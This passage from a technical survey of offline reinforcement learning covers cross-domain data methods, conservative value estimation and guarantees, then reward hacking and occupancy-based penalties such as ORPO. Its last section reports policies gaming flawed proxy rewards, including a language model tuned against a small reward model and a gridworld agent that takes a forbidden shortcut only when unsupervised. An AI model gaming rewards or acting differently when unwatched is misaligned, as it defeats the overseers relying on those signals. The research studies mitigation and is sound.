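A simple baseline pools the source and target datasets and applies implicit Q-learning (IQL), a standard method for learning from fixed data. DARC's correction did not improve on this baseline in *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Long, 2026). DARA, the offline version of DARC, scored a total of 298 on 12 locomotion tasks, compared with 327 for pooled IQL. SRPO, which matches states, scored 321 on the same tasks. On eight tasks with a simulated hand, SRPO scored 51 and pooled IQL scored 301.

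Many later methods filter the source data, keeping the transitions most similar to the target's. These transitions can match the target's dynamics but come from useless behaviour. In *Efficient Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics- and Value-Aligned Data Filtering*, Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a source dataset for a hopping robot, half from random behaviour under the target's own dynamics and half from an expert controlling a version of the robot with a larger head. A filter based on similarity kept only random behaviour, and the resulting policy scored 39. Their method, DVDF, also uses each action's estimated advantage in the source. It kept some of the expert data and scored 67.

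They support this with a bound that has the usual term for the dynamics plus a term for the policy's shortfall in the source. The bound gives no rule for balancing the two. Like the bound Kong and colleagues use, it grows with 1/(1 − γ)², so it is uninformative unless the mismatch is very small.

### Local filtering and estimated values

Xia, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the similarity between source and target separately in different parts of the state space. Their method, LoDADA, groups transitions by next state, usually into 30 or 50 clusters, and trains a classifier in each to distinguish source from target. It keeps 90% of the source data in the most similar clusters and 70% in the least similar. It also gives less weight to source transitions that look unlike the target's, and penalises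 the policy for straying from the actions recorded in the target data.

LoDADA scored a total of 1,207 on 32 gravity and friction tasks, 15.5% more than the best competing method. When Xia and colleagues added different amounts of noise to different regions of the source data, its lead was 29%, as one would expect if local estimates help most with local differences. But stricter filtering did worse, partly because it removed whole regions of the state space. On the hopping robot, LoDADA also did poorly without its penalty for leaving the target's actions, and DARC has no penalty of this kind.

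LoDADA's similarity estimate can also reflect differences in behaviour rather than dynamics, because its classifiers compare the states and actions that lead to similar next states. DARC uses a state-action classifier to remove the effect of behaviour.

Liu and Long judge a source transition by its effect on estimated value instead, because transitions that look alike can lead to very different returns. Their method, TABB, predicts the reward r̂ and next state ŝ′ that the same action would produce in the target, and calculates

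|(r + γV(s′)) − (r̂ + γV(ŝ′))|

where V is a value function learned from target data. Source transitions with a small difference get more weight when TABB learns the values of actions, but the policy itself learns only from target data. In most of the ablation tests, training the policy on source actions as well did serious damage. On HalfCheetah with altered joints, for example, it cut the score from 41.7 to 9.3.

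TABB scored a total of 584 on the 12 locomotion tasks, compared with 451 for MOBODY, the strongest competitor. Two of those tasks account for about three fifths of TABB's lead. On the eight hand tasks, TABB totalled 453 and MOBODY 333.

Liu and Long also tested the similarity assumption directly by replaying 10,000 source actions in the target environment, from the same states, to find the true difference in the formula above. On two tasks, transitions with a higher TABB score had larger true differences. A standard similarity measure, based on optimal transport, did not rank the transitions reliably, and on one task the true difference fell as the measured dissimilarity grew. The test favours TABB because its score is an estimate of the true difference, but it does show that similar transitions can lead to wrong value estimates.

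### Generating target-like data

*Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses DARC's correction to create new data. Its method, CEDGE, trains a diffusion model on source trajectories. As the model generates a trajectory, CEDGE steers it towards transitions that are likely in the target, towards high returns, and away from the source policy's behaviour. It then filters the generated data and trains IQL on what remains together with the target data. On 32 gravity and friction tasks, CEDGE had a total score of 1,504, compared with 1,427 for MOBODY.

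Yang and colleagues also trained IQL on each dataset separately, for HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The table shows their scores averaged over both robots and both kinds of shift.

| Gravity or friction multiplied by | Source only | Target only | Pooled | CEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.4 | 49.0 | 14.4 | 53.9 |
| 0.5 | 51.0 | 36.2 | 55.6 | 42.3 |
| 2 | 34.4 | 44.5 | 42.1 | 52.1 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 54.1 | 24.9 | 58.6 |

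For three of the four shifts, training on the small target dataset alone worked better than pooling it with the source data. Pooled IQL is therefore a weak baseline, and a method can beat it just by limiting the harm from source data. LoDADA's published scores on the same 16 tasks average 42.7, compared with 46.0 for target data alone. CEDGE improves on target data alone by about 4 to 8 points at every level of shift, but pooling does much better than CEDGE with the mildest shift. On HalfCheetah at half gravity, CEDGE scored 2.5 and pooled IQL scored 44.2.

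*RIFT* (Won, Roozbehani and Dahleh, 2026) transfers an estimate of how to improve behaviour. It represents transitions from both environments in a common space, pairs low-reward source transitions with high-reward ones, and fits a simple formula to the differences. It then applies the formula to low-reward target transitions to produce synthetic high-reward ones. Across 24 gravity and body-shape settings, RIFT's total score was 1,319, compared with 1,045 for the best competitor, and it had the highest score in 16 settings.

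RIFT can work even if no source transition resembles the target's, as long as rewards improve in a similar way in both environments. But it selects transitions by immediate reward, which on the toy robot would favour long strides. The IQL stage would then have to learn that long strides lead to falls.

### Which penalty suits which shift

Penalising mismatched transitions is better when the dynamics differ only in certain states or for certain actions, and a policy can do well while avoiding those states or actions. Examples include a disabled joint and a blocked path. The penalty also needs enough target data near the fault to train the classifiers. With five target trajectories, DARC did worse than FOOD on every broken-joint task.

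When the dynamics differ slightly everywhere, a penalty for leaving target recordings gives more guidance because it favours behaviour known to be possible in the target, but the recorded behaviour has to be reasonably good. If the shift is mild enough, using the source data without correction may work best.

If the target permits useful movements that the source does not, a penalty on transitions makes the policy less likely to learn them. Matching states without constraining the actions is more promising, provided the policy can reach those states. When shifts are large and occur throughout the environment, the offline results favour relying mainly on target data, with a penalty that keeps the policy close to the actions recorded in that data.

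## How is a policy kept near the data when only a fixed dataset exists?

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has only recorded data and cannot test a new policy in the source environment, so it must judge untried actions from the recorded ones. Most methods keep the policy close to the recorded actions. This prevents the worst errors but leaves the policy unprepared for states outside the recordings.

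### Why unseen actions look too good

Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. It moves each estimate towards the target

r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

The maximum covers all actions, including those absent from the data, whose values a neural network can only extrapolate. It therefore tends to select overestimates. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent would try the overestimated action, receive less reward than predicted, and correct its estimate. With a fixed dataset, it cannot try the action, so the estimate goes uncorrected.

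Suppose the recordings of the toy robot contain only long strides. A long stride while upright is worth 2.5, and a single short step followed by long strides is worth 2.58. If the network's estimate for short steps is 10, the target for a long stride rises to 7, because Q-learning calculates the target as if the robot will switch to short steps afterwards. If the estimate for short steps is always twice the estimate for long strides, each round of updates changes the long-stride estimate from L to 1 + 1.2L, so it grows without limit. *Offline reinforcement learning* (Kumar and Singh, 2021) shows estimates near ten billion for policies whose true return was negative.

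### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the usual squared error. Their method, CQL, minimises

α E[ln Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_data)] + ½ E[(Q(s, a_data) − target)²]

where the averages run over the recorded states and actions. The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimising it lowers the highest estimates, while the next term raises the estimates for recorded actions. The downward pressure on an action is proportional to exp Q(s, a).

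With α = 1 and estimates of 2.5 for long strides and 10 for short steps, 99.9% of CQL's downward pressure falls on short steps. The squared error does not counteract this, because no recording contains a short step. Once the estimate for short steps has fallen to 0, their share of the pressure is only 8%, so the decline slows. The robot now prefers long strides, so CQL has removed the error but has also ruled out short steps, which are the better gait.

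When the data contain every action, a simpler version of the loss has an exact solution. This version lowers values in proportion to the current policy π, which gives

Q(s, a) = target − α (π(a | s)/π_data(a | s) − 1)

Suppose one of two actions appears 10% of the time in the data, but the policy chooses it 90% of the time. With α = 1, that action's value falls by 8 and the other's rises by 0.89. Averaged over the policy's choices, the value falls by 7.1, which is the chi-squared divergence between the two action distributions. Kumar and colleagues prove that this version of CQL maximises the return minus a multiple of this divergence, averaged over the states the policy visits, so CQL is a form of action-level penalty.

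They also compared predicted and actual returns on three datasets from a simulated hopping robot. A common safeguard, taking the lower of two networks' estimates, overestimated the return by 3.7 million to 26 trillion. BEAR, which constrains the policy to recorded actions, overestimated it by 4 to 1,400. CQL underestimated it by 7 to 43.

Lowering values can also restrict the policy less than constraining its actions. In one set of mazes, no single recording reaches the goal, so the agent has to combine parts of several recordings. CQL succeeded in 54% to 61% of attempts in medium mazes and about 15% in large ones, while none of the competing methods exceeded 8%.

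### Familiar actions in unfamiliar states

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the policy may still encounter a different distribution of states when deployed. In the corridor example, CQL's divergence term averages 0.04, while the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' state visits is 2.0.

A policy that copies the recorded actions perfectly can still end up in states outside the dataset. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, cite unfamiliar starting states, random transitions and disturbances such as wind as causes. This can happen even with a large dataset. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *State Deviation Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that a standard HalfCheetah dataset has a million transitions but only 1,000 starting states, each with 17 dimensions.

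The policy isn't trained on states missing from the dataset, so its actions there may be poor, and a poor action can take it even further from the data. Jiang, Yao and Tan (2023), in *Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a two-legged robot trained with CQL that fails to recover after an outside force knocks it into an unfamiliar state.

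### Steering back towards the recordings

State deviation correction (SDC), the method of Zhang and colleagues, trains the policy to return to familiar states:

1. It adds a little random noise to a recorded state s, which gives a nearby state ŝ.
2. The policy chooses an action in ŝ, and a learned dynamics model predicts the next state.
3. A second model generates a next state that typically follows s in the recordings.
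4. The policy learns to choose high-value actions while keeping the two next states close together.

SDC still uses CQL to estimate values. The size of the noise determines how far from the data the policy learns to recover. If the noise is too small, the policy is never trained on unfamiliar states, and if it is too large, no action can lead to the recorded next state.

In a gridworld test, an obstacle stood between the agent and the goal. Every recorded run started at a height of 0.8 or less, but test runs started between 0.8 and 0.9. CQL and BEAR repeated the recorded behaviour from the wrong height and failed. SDC steered back to the recorded route, as intended, and did much better over five training runs.

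Zhang and colleagues also mixed expert and random recordings in different proportions, keeping the total at a million transitions. The table shows average scores over four random seeds, on a scale where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100.

| Share of random data | HalfCheetah, CQL | HalfCheetah, SDC | Walker2d, CQL | Walker2d, SDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67.8 | 88.4 | 88.3 | 88.8 |
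| 60% | 44.5 | 90.9 | 81.5 | 65.9 |
| 70% | 46.7 | 85.2 | 48.3 | 85.5 |
| 80% | 42.6 | 88.4 | 50.5 | 49.8 |
| 90% | 34.7 | 70.2 | 17.6 | 26.8 |

SDC clearly outperformed CQL on HalfCheetah, but the two methods were close on Hopper, and the Walker2d results were erratic. Kumar and colleagues had reported a score of 92.5 for CQL on a similar HalfCheetah dataset, so weak CQL runs may explain part of the difference.

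### Preferring the better recorded states

SDC steers towards recorded states whether they are good or bad. Mao and colleagues give more weight to valuable ones. Let N(s′ | s) be how often s′ follows s in the recordings, and V(s′) its estimated value. Their method, SCAS, aims for the distribution

N*(s′ | s) ∝ N(s′ | s) exp(αV(s′))

In practice, the policy minimises the squared distance between the predicted next state and the recorded one, weighted by exp(α(V(s′) − V(s))). The paper's printed objective adds this distance to a quantity that the policy maximises, so the distance term needs a minus sign. If two next states follow a state equally often and have values of 2 and 3, the better one gets 73% of the weight with α = 1 and 99% with α = 5. A small α can also make the policy aim between two good states, as forward KL can, because the model predicts a single next state.

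In recorded states, the same term discourages unseen actions, so SCAS does not need CQL. When Mao and colleagues removed CQL from SDC, SDC's value estimates diverged, while those of SCAS stayed close to the true values.

On 12 standard locomotion datasets, with five seeds and the same settings throughout, SCAS scored a total of 810, against 715 for SDC and 709 for CQL. Of its 96-point lead over SDC, 83 points came from the hopping robot. The small gap between SDC and CQL suggests that steering towards any recorded state adds little when the test conditions match the data.

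Mao and colleagues then added random noise to the robots' actions for part of each test run. SCAS scored higher than CQL and SDC at each level of disturbance, and its performance fell less. But SCAS also did well on most tasks without its separate term for maximising value. Its preference for valuable next states therefore improves the policy by itself, and may explain much of the lead over CQL and SDC.

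Jiang and colleagues' method learns which action leads from a perturbed state to the recorded next state, which avoids predicting next states. However, it labels the perturbed state with the original action, and a displaced robot may need a different one. In the comparison by Mao and colleagues, it scored 607, below CQL.

### Limiting the time spent on unseen actions

Cen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Sparse Offline Datasets via Conservative Density Estimation*, apply pessimism to the visitation distribution itself. Their method, CDE, maximises average reward minus an f-divergence from the recorded state-action distribution, with an extra limit on unseen pairs:

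μ(s, a) ≤ ε m(s, a)

Here m is a distribution over pairs of a recorded state and an unseen action. Since m sums to one, the policy can spend at most a share ε of its discounted time on these pairs, so it can try an unseen action occasionally but cannot rely on it.

Density-ratio estimators fail when the recorded probability is zero. CDE therefore compares the policy with a mixture of 90% recorded data and 10% a distribution m. This limits the ratio on unseen state-action pairs to at most ε/0.1, or 0.3 if ε is 0.03. The limit applies only to unseen actions in recorded states, so it does not directly address states missing from the data.

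Cen and colleagues tested CDE on mazes with sparse rewards, using five seeds. In the largest maze, CDE scored 210 and CQL scored 12.5. OptiDICE, a density-ratio method without CDE's limit, scored 156. CDE also had the highest maze scores when the researchers kept only 1% of the trajectories. They attribute CQL's poor value estimates to the sparse rewards, so the comparison reflects how each method computes values as well as where it applies pessimism. On a HalfCheetah task with sparse rewards, CQL succeeded 98% of the time and CDE 82%.

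The limit can also be too strict. With a small ε, the agent got stuck partway through the maze. CDE also requires starting states to have the same distribution in the data and in deployment, so it does not solve the problem in SDC's gridworld test.

### Matching visits in a learned model and the real environment

One can also train a model of the dynamics on the fixed dataset and use it to generate extra transitions for the policy to learn from. There are then three visitation distributions: ν_data for the dataset, ν_model for the policy in the learned model, and ν_real for the policy in the real environment. Earlier methods made the generated data resemble the dataset, for example by lowering rewards where the model is uncertain. But the policy may still behave differently in the real environment.

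Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL*, address both problems. Their method, DAMO, starts from a visitation penalty that splits into two parts:

KL(ν_real ‖ ν_data) = E_real[ln(ν_model/ν_data)] + KL(ν_real ‖ ν_model)

The first part compares generated transitions with recorded ones, and a classifier can estimate the ratio. The second compares the policy's behaviour in the two environments, but there are no samples from ν_real. DAMO replaces the second KL term with a general f-divergence and uses a change of variables like DualDICE's to obtain

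max over π, min over Q of (1 − γ) E[Q(s₀, a₀)] + α E_model[f*(Φ/α)]

Φ = r − α ln(ν_model/ν_data) + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

f* is the convex conjugate of f, the function that defines the divergence. (The preprint has ln r in Φ, but its other formulas use r.) The value function minimises this objective and the policy maximises it, using only starting states and generated transitions.

Zhou and colleagues state that this is equivalent to the original objective, but the formula can overvalue risky actions. For example, in a one-step task with γ = 0, a perfect model and a policy that matches the data, both parts of the penalty are zero, so the objective should equal the average reward. With KL as the divergence, the formula gives α ln E[exp(r/α)] instead. With α = 1, it values a coin toss between rewards of 0 and 2 at 1.43, when the average is 1. The error disappears when each action has only one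 outcome, as with the simulated robots in their tests.

DAMO averages 74.1 on 12 locomotion datasets with four seeds, compared with 73.2 for MOBILE, the strongest competitor. (The published averages, 74.4 and 72.2, do not match the individual scores.) On a hopping-robot dataset, leaving out the comparison with recorded transitions led to inflated values and poor performance. Leaving out the comparison between environments reduced performance late in training. DAMO scored zero on random recordings of the two-legged walker, where staying near the data gives little useful guidance.

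### What a pessimistic method can guarantee

A pessimistic method estimates each policy's return and subtracts a penalty that is larger when less data supports the estimate. The standard guarantee is that, with enough data, the method does nearly as well as any policy the dataset covers, even if the policy that collected the data is poor. The coverage coefficient C(π) is the largest ratio of μ_π(s, a) to μ_data(s, a), and it extends the C* of the first section to any policy π.

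Suppose the pessimistic estimate Ĵ never exceeds the true return and falls below it by at most B(π). If π̂ is the policy with the highest estimate, then for every π

J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π) ≥ J(π) − B(π)

With finitely many states and actions, the uncertainty about a state-action pair shrinks as one over the square root of the number of times it appears in the data. Averaging this over π's visits gives B(π) on the order of √(K C(π)/N), where N is the number of recorded transitions and K is the number of pairs π visits. If C(π) is ten times larger and K is unchanged, keeping B(π) the same therefore requires ten times as much data. The guarantee does not apply if π uses an action missing from the data.

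CQL's theorem compares the learned policy only with the policy that produced the data. CDE's theorem compares it with the optimal policy, but allows a shortfall of 2Rmax/(1 − γ) times the total variation between the recorded and optimal state distributions. More data does not reduce this term. If the toy robot chose its gaits by coin toss during recording, the term is 1.8 against a best return of 2.8, even though C* is only 2.6.

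A change in dynamics after recording weakens the guarantee further. If the change alters any policy's return by at most Δ, then

J_new(π̂) ≥ J_new(π) − B(π) − 2Δ

More recordings from the old environment reduce B(π) but not Δ. If γ = 0.99, the mismatch is 1% per step and the maximum return is 100, Lobel and Parr's upper bound on Δ is 49.7. The possible loss of 2Δ is then up to 99.4, almost the whole range of returns.

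New starting states leave the recorded transitions valid but can greatly increase C. If a share ρ of episodes start in a given state, that state accounts for at least (1 − γ)ρ of the discounted time. For example, if a tenth of deployed episodes start in a state that makes up one in a million of the recorded states, and γ = 0.99, then C is at least 1,000 for every policy. If the state is missing from the data, C is infinite for every policy, as in SDC's gridworld test. SDC can still work there because nearby positions behave alike, which C does not take into account.

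### When the dataset is corrupted

These guarantees assume accurate recordings. If the recordings are corrupted, a conservative penalty can favour the wrong behaviour. Suppose a policy chooses the right action 90% of the time. If the recorded behaviour does the same, CQL's divergence term is zero. If corruption reduces that action's recorded share to 10%, the term rises to 7.1. The penalty then pushes the policy towards the wrong action, even if all recorded rewards are correct.

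*CAWR* (2025) calls a related problem over-conservatism. When the data are poor or corrupted, a constraint such as CQL's can make the policy miss good actions in the dataset.

Staying near the data may help when the recorded behaviour is sound and only the recorded rewards are wrong. *ADG* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work finding that certain biases in offline learning can unintentionally protect against corrupted rewards.

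Corrupted states are harder to handle. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) reports that IQL and a variant designed to resist corruption still perform much worse when observations are corrupted, or when several parts of the record are corrupted at once.

Removing corrupted records only partly restores performance. Liu and colleagues added random noise to some of the states in recordings of three simulated robots. They trained CQL, IQL and three other methods on the clean data, the corrupted data, and the corrupted data with every noisy sample removed. Performance on the filtered data still fell short of performance on the clean data, particularly when they started with only 10% of the dataset. They attribute this shortfall to gaps in the recorded sequences. For CQL, which learns from individual transitions,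 reduced coverage may be a better explanation.

One method uses a diffusion model to find noisy samples in the dataset and repair them. For algorithms such as CQL and IQL, it was about as effective as perfect filtering, which would require knowing in advance which samples were corrupt.

*Drift Q-Learning* (2026) tests a different kind of damage by replacing 20%, 30% or 40% of the actions with random ones during data collection. If the robot carried out those actions, the records are still accurate, but the recorded behaviour is worse. In a maze task, ReBRAC, which penalises departures from recorded actions, did better than the paper's method, DriftQL, at 20% and 30% but worse at 40%. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, DriftQL was best at all three levels. The maze result fits the idea that close imitation becomes less useful as the recorded behaviour gets worse, although the two methods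 differ in other ways.

A noise detector would probably miss consistent bad behaviour. If a robot repeatedly takes the same unsafe shortcut, the recordings can be free of noise, and a conservative method will still favour the shortcut.

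## Does staying near a trusted policy stop the exploitation of a flawed reward?

A policy can behave badly even in its training environment if the reward matches the designer's aim only on familiar behaviour. For example, the traffic controller blocked on-ramps to raise average speed. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a visitation penalty can limit this damage, and it brought large benefits in their experiments. In later tests, the same penalty often ruled out good policies along with bad ones.

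### When a proxy counts as hacked

Write R for the true reward, R̃ for the proxy and π₀ for the base policy. As before, Laidlaw and colleagues multiply returns by 1 − γ, so J is an average reward. Let Z be the true reward minus its average over the base policy's visits, divided by its standard deviation σ_R over those visits. Z̃ is the same for the proxy, with standard deviation σ. The proxy is r-correlated if

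E₀[Z̃ Z] = r, with r > 0

where E₀ averages over the state-action pairs that the base policy visits. In this notation, reward hacking means that a policy optimised for the proxy has J(π, R) < J(π₀, R).

The correlation requirement excludes rewards such as −R, which lowers the true reward R when maximised but which nobody would call a proxy for R. The base policy provides a threshold because a designer could have kept it instead of an optimised policy that does worse. Under an earlier definition by Skalse and colleagues, a proxy was unhackable only if it was equivalent to the true reward up to scaling, which real proxies rarely are.

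A proxy reward can be unsafe to maximise even when it correlates highly with the true reward. Suppose the base policy splits nearly all its time equally between two situations, one where both rewards are +1 and one where both are −1. It spends the remaining 0.01% of its time in a third situation, where the proxy is +3 and the true reward is −10. The correlation under the base policy is 0.99, but a policy that maximises the proxy stays in the third situation if it can.

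Learned rewards can also meet the definition. If a reward model's mean squared error on the base policy's behaviour is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least 1 − ε. For example, an error of 20% of the variance ensures a correlation of at least 0.8, but only on the base policy's behaviour.

### A lower bound on the true reward

Theorem 5.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues applies to any policy that visits only state-action pairs the base policy also visits:

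[J(π, R) − J(π₀, R)]/σ_R ≥ (1/r) × { [J(π, R̃) − J(π₀, R̃)]/σ − √((1 − r²) χ²) }

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the policy's state-action distribution μ from the base policy's, μ₀. Suppose r is 0.8 and the policy raises the proxy return by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true return rises by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so improvement is no longer guaranteed.

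The proof considers the difference Z̃ − rZ. Over the base policy's visits its average is zero and its variance is 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². Moving from the base policy to π changes its average by

Σ (μ − μ₀)(Z̃ − rZ) = Σ [√μ₀ (Z̃ − rZ)] × [(μ − μ₀)/√μ₀]

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of the product of Σ μ₀(Z̃ − rZ)² and Σ (μ − μ₀)²/μ₀. The first sum is 1 − r² and the second is χ². So the proxy gain minus r times the true gain, both in standard deviations, is at most √((1 − r²)χ²), and rearranging gives the theorem.

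Multiplying the right-hand side by rσ and dropping constants gives an objective that needs no access to the true reward during training:

maximise J(π, R̃) − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²)

A correlation of 0.8 gives a weight of 0.6σ, and a weight of σ is enough even for a worthless proxy. In the example with three situations, the weight is 0.13σ. Always staying in the bad situation has a χ² of about 10,000, so the penalty is 12.9σ against a proxy gain of 3σ. Always staying in the good situation gains σ for a penalty of 0.13σ. The good situation therefore scores higher under the penalised objective, although the bad one scores higher under the proxy alone.

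The guarantee's condition is hard to meet. By the same inequality, no policy can raise the proxy by more than √χ² standard deviations. For the bound to be positive, a policy has to achieve more than 60% of this maximum when r is 0.8, and more than 87% when r is 0.5. For every r below 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a positive bound. In these environments, optimising the penalised objective returns the base policy, which avoids reward hacking but misses the available improvement.

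### How ORPO works

Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO) turns this objective into a reward that an ordinary algorithm can maximise. Differentiating √χ² with respect to the policy's visits shows that each pair should receive

R′(s, a) = R̃(s, a) − (λ/√χ²) × μ(s, a)/μ₀(s, a)

With λ = 0.6σ and χ² = 1, a pair that the policy visits as often as the base policy does loses 0.6σ, and a pair it visits ten times as often loses 6σ. Each iteration has four steps:

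1. Run both the current policy and the base policy, and collect the same number of trajectories from each.
2. Train a discriminator to estimate the logarithm of μ/μ₀.
3. Estimate χ² from the discriminator's output, then calculate the new rewards.
4. Update the policy with PPO.

ORPO can collect new base trajectories whenever it needs them, so it avoids FOOD's main difficulty, which was having only five recordings for all of training. The ratio is still hard to estimate where the base policy rarely goes, and exponentiating the discriminator's output magnifies small errors. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore limit the size of the penalty at each step and leave out the most extreme 1% of values at each end when they estimate χ². Training without the limit failed with numerical errors. With the limit, a policy that enters a region the base policy never visits receives a finite penalty, although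 the theory requires an infinite one.

### Results in five environments

Three of the environments are simulators in which the proxy and true rewards conflict in a realistic way. Two of them appeared earlier in this report. In traffic control, the true reward depends on commute times, and in glucose control for patients with diabetes, it measures health risk. In the third, a pandemic simulator, the policy chooses lockdown levels and the proxy reward omits the political cost. The base policies in these simulators are learned by imitating existing controllers or strategies.

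The fourth environment is a gridworld where a robot waters tomatoes. If the robot stands in a sprinkler, all the tomatoes appear to be watered and the proxy reward is high. The fifth uses a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. A reward model with 70 million parameters serves as the proxy, and one with 8 billion stands in for the true reward.

The table shows the median true return over five random seeds, with the best penalty weight for each method. Traffic and glucose returns are in thousands.

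| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Action-level KL | Action-level chi-squared | State-action KL | State-action chi-squared | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
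| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – | – |

Without a penalty, every policy performed far worse than its base policy. In glucose control, the state-action chi-squared penalty prevented this and closed 86% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward. Action-level penalties prevented the drop but gave no improvement, which fits the earlier result that they offer no general guarantee. For the single-response language model, the two kinds of penalty are equal.

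The pandemic results are weaker. The best penalty, KL on states alone, reached −10.24 and closed about a fifth of the gap. The policy trained on the true reward probably behaves quite differently from the historical strategies that the base policy imitates, so a penalty for leaving those strategies also limits improvement on the true reward.

### Choosing the weight without the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues chose each penalty weight using the true reward, which a designer who needs a proxy does not have. This is fair for comparing penalties, since every method had the same advantage, but it overstates how well a designer could expect a penalty to work.

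Training can fail badly if the penalty weight is slightly too low. In the traffic environment, the best weight for the state-action chi-squared penalty was 0.00004. Halving it left the median close to its best value, but the standard deviation rose from 0.06 to 30, so some runs must have hacked the proxy. At a quarter of the best weight, the median fell to −54. Monitoring the proxy return would not reveal this failure, because hacking raises it.

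A high weight wasn't always safe either. In glucose control σ is 0.05, so 0.05 is the largest weight the theory can give, whatever the correlation. At that weight the policy scored −113.3, below the base policy's −72.6. This could not happen if ORPO maximised its objective exactly, because the base policy incurs no penalty and any policy with a higher penalised return than the base policy must also have a higher true return. Errors in the estimated ratios or in the policy updates are the likely cause.

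The best weight in glucose control was 0.01, or 0.2σ, a value the theory gives only when the correlation is 0.98. The best weights in traffic and the tomato gridworld were also 0.2σ, so it is a reasonable first guess, but three environments are weak evidence for a general rule.

For the language model, the chi-squared penalty was much easier to tune than the KL penalty. It beat the base policy at weights from 0.0008 to 0.08, while KL beat it only at 0.025 and 0.08. Laidlaw and colleagues also had another language model compare the responses with those of the base policy. At the best weights, the median win rate was 52.8% for chi-squared and 51.5% for KL. The gap was much larger for the worst of the five runs, which won 52.0% of comparisons with chi-squared and only 11.9% with KL.

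### When no weight works

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski's *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, mentioned earlier for KL, uses four gridworlds to test whether any penalty weight favours the policy trained on the true reward (the intended policy) over both the safe reference and the policy that exploits the flaw (the hacking policy). They call the reference the frozen policy because it learns in a version of the gridworld without the exploit and then stops learning.

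In Box Moving, the agent should push a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom gives a spurious bonus. In Absent Supervisor, the agent is forbidden to take a shortcut but is punished for it only when a supervisor is present, which is half the time. Tomato Watering has a bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato. In Rocks and Diamonds, diamonds give a reward of 1 per step and rocks give -1, but the agent can flip a switch that makes each rock appear to give 10.

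The table shows the number of runs, out of ten, in which the intended policy ranks above both others for at least one weight. The policies either choose actions with probabilities that rise smoothly with estimated value (softmax), or take the best action except for a 5% chance of taking a random one.

| Choice of actions | Penalty | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
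|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | √(chi-squared) | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax | KL | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Best action, 5% random | √(chi-squared) | 6 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Best action, 5% random | KL | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

A suitable weight existed in 42 of the 160 cases, but the same weight may not work for all 42.

A simple rule explains when a weight exists. Let the intended policy gain a in proxy return over the frozen policy at a divergence of D, and let the hacking policy gain b at a divergence of D′, with b larger than a. The intended policy beats the frozen one if λ < a/D. It beats the hacking policy if λ(D′ − D) > b − a, which requires D′ to be larger than D. Some λ meets both conditions exactly when

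a/D > b/D′

The intended policy must earn more proxy reward per unit of divergence than the hack. If the intended policy gains 2 at a divergence of 2, a hack that gains 9 must have a divergence above 9. In Rocks and Diamonds, the intended policy does not meet this condition in any run, probably because a rock appears to be worth ten diamonds. In Absent Supervisor, the exploit only shortens a path, so it gains little extra reward.

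A divergence measures only how much a policy's visits differ from the reference's, so a large improvement and a hack can be equally far from the reference. Suppose the reference spends 1% of its time using a better technique and 1% in front of a faulty sensor. A policy that raises either share to 50%, and reduces everything else in proportion, has a KL divergence of 1.6 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 24. Because the penalties are identical, the policy with the higher proxy reward scores higher overall, whatever the penalty weight.

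This does not contradict Theorem 5.1. The theorem gives a weight that avoids losses relative to the base policy, and at that weight the frozen policy may score highest. The test also does not show that ORPO would fail in these gridworlds, because Opryshko and colleagues score three finished policies and do not train with the penalty. Training with it might find a modest improvement between the frozen policy and the intended one.

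The choice of reference policy probably explains much of the contrast with the other tomato gridworld, where ORPO did so well. Laidlaw and colleagues made that base policy by training on the true reward and then adding a 10% chance of a random action. An excellent policy was therefore close to the base policy, and the penalty only had to let training remove some noise. The frozen policy in Tomato Watering was never trained in the full environment, so it may be much further from the best behaviour.

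### Judging new experience by its effect

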